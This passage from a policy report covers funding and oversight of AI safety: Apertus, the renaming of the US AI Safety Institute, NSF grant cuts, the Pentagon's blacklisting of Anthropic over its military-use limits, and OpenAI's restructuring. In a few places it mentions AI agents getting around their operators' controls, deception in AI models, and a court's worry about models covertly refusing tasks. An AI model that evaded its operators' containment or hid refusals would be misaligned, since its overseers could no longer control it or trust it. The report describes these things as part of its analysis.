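For now, the better reply is that Apertus adds little to what people can already download. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, has said that it is not meant to compete with the most advanced private models, so this reply may hold for some time. The reply would not hold for the company that Tan and colleagues propose, which is supposed to compete with those models. Such a company could keep its weights private, but then the public could not inspect what it had paid for. Their paper's seven keys to success include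 market strategy, public support and good governance, but not safety testing.

### What the public funders bought

Openness is the easiest result to verify, because anyone can download Apertus and its code. It is harder to attribute to public money, since the Allen Institute was just as open when philanthropists funded it. The Swiss team's legal care is easier to attribute to public money, because the team gave up a twelfth of its English data to respect owners' later wishes, which a company racing its competitors would have been tempted not to do. No court has yet confirmed that this was enough, but outsiders can check the work using the published scripts.

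The funders bought less independence than they might have hoped. Swiss institutions control the model and can run it without a foreign company's permission, which is valuable for a canton with confidential documents. But Alps uses American chips, and SATW considers Switzerland lucky to have bought them before the United States restricted exports. The team also adapted its training software from NVIDIA's and used Alibaba's Qwen to judge whether answers reflected Swiss values. OpenEuroLLM has a similar problem, because the American chip designer AMD had already bought one of its leading partners, the Finnish laboratory Silo AI.

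There is little sign that anyone paid specifically for safety. The tests on Apertus were reasonable for a weak model, and the developers reported poor scores along with good ones, but they left it to others to prevent jailbreaks. Independent safety tests would be cheap to fund. The Swiss AI Initiative gave out 8.5 million GPU hours in its third call for large projects. Reserving 1% for such tests would provide 85,000 hours, worth about $130,000 at the price Tan and colleagues use.

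## US research and standards agencies after the change of government

The funders of Apertus asked for little safety work, but two US federal agencies did ask for it under President Joe Biden. The standards agency NIST set up an AI Safety Institute, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid universities to study how to make AI systems safe. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with different priorities. His administration kept the government's model testing but renamed the institute twice, rewrote the terms for its partners and cancelled well over a thousand NSF grants, most of them on subjects other than AI safety.

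### Safety work before 2025

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry but has no power to regulate AI companies. It announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on Biden's instructions, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes August 2024 agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute could suggest improvements, but the companies did not have to make them.

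The institute also ran a consortium, which began in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. The laboratory may share its staff and equipment under such an agreement, but it cannot legally pay its partner. Members gave their time and in return could help shape NIST's guidelines on testing AI.

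NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals on systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as the software in a self-driving car. It excluded work that would make a system safer only as a side effect of better ordinary performance. NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly distributed. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, which went to 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov, an average of just under $1 million each.

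Open Philanthropy, a private donor, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If all of it had gone to the first 11 projects, it would have covered 46% of their cost. The true share was probably lower, because NSF held a second round with a deadline in January 2024. Open Philanthropy's influence came from choosing to help fund a programme on a subject it already cared about.

### A new agreement for the consortium

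In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's republication of the article, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of members. It asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also dropped work on tracing the origin of content and labelling AI-generated material.

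The consortium paid its members nothing, so these were conditions on taking part. A foundation-funded university team testing whether a bank's AI model treats Black applicants unfairly, for example, could refuse to sign the new agreement, leave the consortium and continue its work. It would lose its chance to shape NIST's guidelines and might worry about its next federal grant, but it would not have to lay anyone off.

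Four months later, Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, so a company that ignores the order can lose sales (Michigan Public, 2025). The order defines partisan bias to include diversity, equity and inclusion.

There is little evidence of how the consortium's members responded to the new wording. Wired's account relied partly on anonymous researchers, and a few people's reactions cannot show what 200 organisations did. The consortium's later work is better evidence. In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium, widened its scope and required existing members to sign another amendment. FedScoop described this as part of a continuing move away from safety, and traced it to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for the consortium to help promote AI development.

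The consortium's vocabulary changed more than its subjects. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) lists a task group on bias and other limitations of generative AI, and another on chemical and biological security. NIST described the second as a restart of a group from the consortium's "previous incarnation", which means the work had stopped for a time. By October the consortium also had a group on monitoring and containing AI agents, a subject that a researcher from the old consortium would probably have called AI safety.

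### Cancelled grants

In April 2025, NSF began to end grants that no longer matched its priorities, citing research on diversity and misinformation as examples. By summer it had ended more than 1,500 grants, originally worth more than $1 billion in total. Education research lost the most. Some of the misinformation projects probably dealt with AI-generated text or images, but the public lists of cancelled grants have no category for AI safety, so they don't show how much safety research stopped.

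Safe Learning-Enabled Systems seems to have been affected less than one might expect. NSF has archived the call for proposals, but the last deadline passed a year before Trump took office, so the change of government cannot explain why the call closed. At least one project appears to be continuing. GrantEngine, a website that copies grant records, lists an award of up to $400,000 for testing safety methods on small self-driving race cars, with support from Open Philanthropy and an end date of July 2027. The award number begins with 26, which normally stands for fiscal year 2026, so NSF probably issued the award, or moved it to a new university, well after the cancellations began.

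Researchers have also described rewording their proposals. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that NSF staff were searching grants for a list of terms that included "bias". In machine learning, bias can mean unfair treatment of a group, but it can also mean a constant that a neural network adds in its calculations, so a word search could flag a purely mathematical project. The evidence of rewording comes from individual accounts, and researchers who have replaced "fairness" with "reliability" to keep a grant have good reason not to talk about it.

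On 7 August 2025, Trump signed an executive order requiring each agency to have senior political appointees review its calls for grant proposals and its awards. Where applicable, awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and peer reviewers' opinions are only advisory. Trump also ordered officials to revise the standard terms so that an agency can end a grant for its own convenience.

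Under this procedure, an appointee could reject a four-year project on detecting deception in AI models as unimportant, even if reviewers gave it their highest score. If the project were funded, another appointee could end it after a year. A professor who needs four years to train a doctoral student might reasonably choose a subject less likely to lose funding. But the order has no rule for or against AI safety, and an appointee who worried about AI agents escaping control could use the same powers to support safety research.

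### What the government may ask in return

The US government does not have to fund AI safety, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what it may demand from those it funds. The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to organisations fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that this condition violated the American organisations' freedom of speech.

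Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may define what a programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The court left in place a separate ban by Congress on spending the money to promote prostitution. The required policy, however, also affected what recipients could say outside the programme, because an organisation cannot hold the government's opinion only while it spends federal money.

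A laboratory might, for example, have a $900,000 NSF grant to build a monitor that stops AI agents from deleting files, and foundation money to study whether hiring software marks down women. NSF is allowed to fund monitors and not hiring studies, forbid the laboratory to spend the grant on the hiring study, and audit its spending. It cannot make the laboratory give up the foundation's study to keep the grant, or require it to declare that research on fairness is ideological.

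The rule is harder to apply if NSF cancels a grant it has already awarded for a study of hiring software. NSF could argue that it has redefined what its programme pays for. The researchers could reply that NSF is punishing a viewpoint, especially if it still funds studies of bias against conservatives. In a 1998 case about arts grants, the Supreme Court gave the government wide freedom to choose whom it funds, but suggested that it could not use grants to suppress ideas it disliked.

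The consortium agreement is probably lawful under Roberts's distinction, because NIST was describing the consortium's own work and members could study fairness elsewhere. Whether the order on chatbots is lawful would depend on how far it reaches. An agency can specify how the model it buys should answer, but it would have a weaker legal case if it refused to deal with a company because of a different chatbot the company offers to the public.

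Courts have disagreed about the cancelled grants, largely over which court should hear the cases. In June 2025, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. She found it likely that the agencies had discriminated by viewpoint in targeting work on diversity, and that their form letters did not explain the cancellations. In August, an appeals court refused to suspend her order.

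In the same month, however, a judge in New York declined to order NSF to restore grants in 16 states. Then, in a case about health research, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that claims for cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project. A laboratory that wins there two years later may recover its costs, but its staff may have left by then.

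Free speech claims are more likely to stay in the ordinary courts. In September 2025, a judge in Boston ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Harvard by cutting off about $2.2 billion in research money, and the government appealed. Anthropic later won a retaliation ruling in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### From AI Safety Institute to US CAISI

The First Amendment gives a safety body inside the government much less protection than one outside it. An administration can generally decide what its own agencies study and publish, and the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. The AI Safety Institute therefore depended on the goodwill of its superiors.

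In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fears of deep cuts at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, but noted that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing. In March, NIST dismissed about 70 recently hired or promoted employees across the agency. In June, four months after Britain renamed AISI, Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

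NIST (2025) described US CAISI as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists further tasks, including ensuring American dominance of international AI standards and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation. Lutnick still wanted companies to have somewhere to get a model checked for safety, but he promised not to regulate them. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

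MacKenzie was largely right about testing. US CAISI kept evaluating models for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. MeriTalk reported that US CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

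The new mandate also requires the same body to find faults in American models and to help American companies compete abroad. These duties conflict because a report of a serious fault would be useful to those companies' competitors.

### Who decides, and what gets published

US CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

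US CAISI also has little say over what happens to the models it tests. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the agency seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the company had to take it offline, and that the results had little influence on the decision. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders with access to the president had more influence.

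Outsiders have also found it harder to see the center's work. In May, the Department of Commerce removed the description of the three new company agreements from its website. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped US CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking about this in August, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

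US agencies still publish some work on AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October US CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

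In late 2024, the AI Safety Institute and AISI published joint test results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the evaluations that NIST has publicised in 2026, the only named models come from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. The administration may be sparing American companies embarrassment. However, US CAISI needed nobody's permission to test the Chinese models, because they were free to download, and it may also have good security reasons to withhold details of how an unreleased American model can break into computers. Publishing a short summary of each test, without those details, would help show whether the administration is protecting American companies from embarrassment.

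The center took its current name, CAISSI, after an order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A change in who directs its staff may matter more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

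Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because working closely with advisers makes it easier to consult them and to overrule them. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check what role the center was supposed to have.

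### The budget and Congress

The Associated Press puts US CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology modernisation fund. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as US CAISI. In their safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and US CAISI with none. US CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish, but money probably explains part of the difference. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, might favour a larger budget.

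Some members of both parties want to write the center into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill from February 2026 that would do this. Four months later, the House science committee approved a similar bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House bill would authorise $20 million, the most the chamber's budget rules allowed, although an earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

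Establishing the center in law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who can earn far more at an AI company. The White House could still withhold a report unless Congress also required publication. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

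## The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

While US CAISI tested Anthropic's models for danger, the US Department of Defense tried to make the company remove two limits on military use. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without human control. In March 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work, calling it a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

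Anthropic differs from the charities and public laboratories in this report. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, and the Pentagon was buying a product from it, not giving it a grant. The case is still useful because the Pentagon's demands are on record, while outsiders can only guess what most public funders of AI wanted to change. The Pentagon named the safety limits it wanted removed, set a deadline and threatened a penalty, and much of the correspondence became evidence in court.

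### The contract and the limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who had earlier ordered NSF to restore grants in California, wrote the order. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, models for national security customers, from March 2025. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first leading AI model approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

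By January 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed some of its ordinary commercial restrictions for the Pentagon, and it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But its policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what officers typed into Claude, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the rules. It also could not alter or switch off a copy that the Pentagon had installed. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

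### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. In January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

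From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he did not think Claude was reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought the law did not account for AI. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of location records that its staff would never have time to read. A model could turn them into a timeline of each person's movements without the agency collecting anything new.

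Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If both sides meant what they said, they mainly disagreed about who could forbid these uses. The surveillance limit still mattered in practice, because Parnell's assurance covered only what the law already banned, and Amodei thought the law was out of date.

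Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

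Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

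The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei another draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in his memorandum justifying the designation, he had called Anthropic a "hostile party".

### Two laws on supply chain risk

The Pentagon made the designation under two procurement laws. Mayer Brown noted that no American company had received one before. Under the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those that command troops or form part of a weapon. The secretary can do this only if there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert the system. A typical case might be a foreign manufacturer that hides a switch in a radio so that its government can turn the radio off in wartime.

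The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers a wider range of information technology, and threats from "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it (Mondaq, 2026). Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, so two sets of judges examined largely the same events.

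Hegseth's post went further than either law. Both designations covered only a contractor's work for the Pentagon. A company that builds both fighters and airliners, for example, might have to stop using Claude on the fighter's software but could keep using it for the airliner. Hegseth's post would have required the company to stop all dealings with Anthropic.

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims.

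The government's justification came from Michael's four-page memorandum. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody contradicted Anthropic's evidence that it could not access an installed model. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using. The government dropped its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

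Lin decided that this did not make Anthropic a supply chain risk under § 3252. The law also requires the secretary to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and Lin found nothing in the record showing which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she wrote that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding about its technology.

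Lin's free speech ruling depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk increased when the company became more hostile in the press.

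The judge made her injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she accepted that it could choose any supplier. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one.

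Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company means no harm and cannot access the model after delivery.

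Katsas then explained why refusals might endanger the military. He noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. He reasoned that since Anthropic could train its contractual limits into a future model, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

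Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it much less persuasive. The refusals in her record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

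Hidden refusals are still a fair concern. A test of 1,000 requests would miss a refusal that occurs once in 10,000 requests about nine times in ten. But the Pentagon would face the same problem with another company's model, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon which uses it objected to, and a saboteur would be unlikely to disclose that.

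The majority accepted that the Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice § 4713 requires. It called this a harmless error, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may be true, but this reasoning excuses a secretary from giving notice because he had already made up his mind. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on AI policy.

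Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being officially designated a national security threat.

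The courts could reach opposite results on the designations because the laws differ, but they also disagreed about Hegseth's motive, which the wording of the laws cannot explain. Katsas's best evidence is Hegseth's ultimatum, which came two days before Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing.

Lin replied that the press was already covering the dispute when Hegseth made the threat. She also concluded that signing would not have helped, citing a later filing in which the government raised the fear that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what it had signed. That filing is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. His announcement and Michael's memorandum support her view much better, because both men cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason. Hegseth probably wanted both the contract term and a public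 punishment.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complained that an American company now gets less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

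The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

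For now, Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order to contractors. The § 4713 designation still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own contracts, including subcontractors' work. A contractor whose agreement includes the relevant clause must check for new exclusions at least every three months. If it finds that it has used a banned product in the work, it must report this within three business days.

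### May a supplier limit a lawful use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and the law, not a software supplier, should decide how a military acts. Soldiers also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If a swarm of drones were approaching a base, the officer in charge would have no time to call the company.

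Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

Anthropic's best argument is that a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also knew things about Claude that the Pentagon might not, and Amodei told Michael that the limits came from how the models behave and fail. If the government punishes companies for refusing unsafe uses, their engineers have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members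 feared similar treatment.

These arguments are mostly compatible. The Pentagon can insist on all lawful uses, Anthropic can refuse, and the Pentagon can then take its money elsewhere. Hegseth's order to contractors is much harder to defend, because the drone problem doesn't justify stopping an airliner manufacturer from using Claude to write marketing copy.

The surviving designation falls between a decision not to buy from Anthropic and a punishment for Anthropic's refusal. Like any buyer, the Pentagon may care about what goes into a product, and it has some reason to control which AI its weapons makers use. But it could have written that requirement into its contracts without officially calling Anthropic a security risk, a label that may frighten customers outside defence.

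The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic forbids. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except the two limits. Both accounts could be accurate if the other restrictions remained only because the parties never signed a new agreement. In that case, the Pentagon could have got most of what it wanted by accepting the two limits.

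### The contract was a small part of the pressure

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The contract's full $200 million would have been 1.4% of that, or 0.7% if spread evenly over the two years at $100 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million of revenue in a little over two days, on average. The $200 million was also an upper limit. Brookings' 2024 review of federal AI contracts found that agencies had committed only about 15% of the potential value, and at that rate Anthropic's contract would have been worth about $30 million.

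Losing the contract was therefore a weak threat, and Amodei's offers to help with the move suggest he could accept it. Losing other customers was a much stronger threat. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures, if left in place, could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the contract could have paid in an average year. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

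The estimate of billions in lost business was Anthropic's own, and the company had a reason to make it large because it was asking a judge for protection. Lin's first injunction came within a month of the announcement and limited the damage. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic still put its lost business in the billions. The threat was serious but did not cripple the company. Its revenue had grown quickly in the meantime, and its shares closed 17% above their offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading.

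Thousands of firms depend on defence contracts, and Hegseth tried to use that dependence to make them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Lin called this a secondary boycott, which means pressuring a company through the businesses it deals with. A government can do this even to a developer that takes no public money, so a developer cannot protect its safety limits just by turning down government contracts.

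The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. It gave itself six months to replace Claude and used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reported. In April, officials began discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for war or for its supply chain.

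Anthropic kept the two limits even after the threatened losses had grown to many times the value of the contract. But it was willing to drop most of its other restrictions, and it had already given the Pentagon looser rules than its commercial customers had. Ordinary bargaining with a valued customer may have loosened Anthropic's restrictions more than the ultimatum did.

### What OpenAI agreed to

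At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Yet in July OpenAI published principles for its national security work, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two are very close to the limits Anthropic refused to drop, and Anthropic had not asked for the third.

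The wording of the contracts may explain why the Pentagon accepted this. A clause against illegal surveillance would be compatible with "all lawful uses", because it would forbid only what was already illegal. A clause against directing weapons might depend on the Pentagon's own rules about human control. The clauses would then add no restrictions beyond existing law and policy, and a later administration could loosen them by changing the policy.

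Amodei suspected something similar, and in a message to employees that was later leaked, he called OpenAI's reported safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the goodwill of its biggest public customer, so his opinion needs checking against the contracts. OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone.

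If OpenAI's limits are as strict as they sound, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly the same terms it had blacklisted Anthropic for requesting. That would support Lin's finding that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public stance. If the limits only repeat the law, the Pentagon used competition between suppliers to get weaker limits, which a large buyer can legally do. A group of employees at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

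### The safety policy Anthropic changed that week

Anthropic also loosened one of its safety promises in the week of the ultimatum. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

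Despite the timing, there is evidence against the idea that Anthropic was trying to please the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted different contract terms, which the new policy did not provide. Lin's detailed account of the emails, the meeting and the threats does not mention the policy. A comprehensive rewrite would also have taken longer than the three days between the ultimatum and the deadline, though the dispute had begun in the autumn.

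An indirect link is possible, since a company that might lose billions in revenue could become less willing to promise a pause. No public evidence shows that Anthropic reasoned this way. Competition with other developers is the more likely explanation, because the exception depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of them.

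## OpenAI, from donations to conditions set by state attorneys general

California and Delaware have a legal say in how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is run, because it began as a charity and a charity still controls it. Hegseth had no such say at Anthropic, though he could threaten its sales. In October 2025 the two states' attorneys general let OpenAI restructure in return for written terms on safety. A year later both were investigating the company, and California sued it on 16 November 2026.

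### What the public gives a charity, and what it may ask

As a charity, OpenAI has received public money in the form of uncollected tax, beginning with its donors' deductions. A donor in the top American tax bracket, where the rate is 37%, can save up to $3.7 million in federal income tax by giving a charity $10 million. The gift then costs her as little as $6.3 million, and the Treasury covers the rest. OpenAI received roughly $135 million in donations, so at the same rate its donors may have saved up to $50 million, though the true figure depends on their private tax returns.

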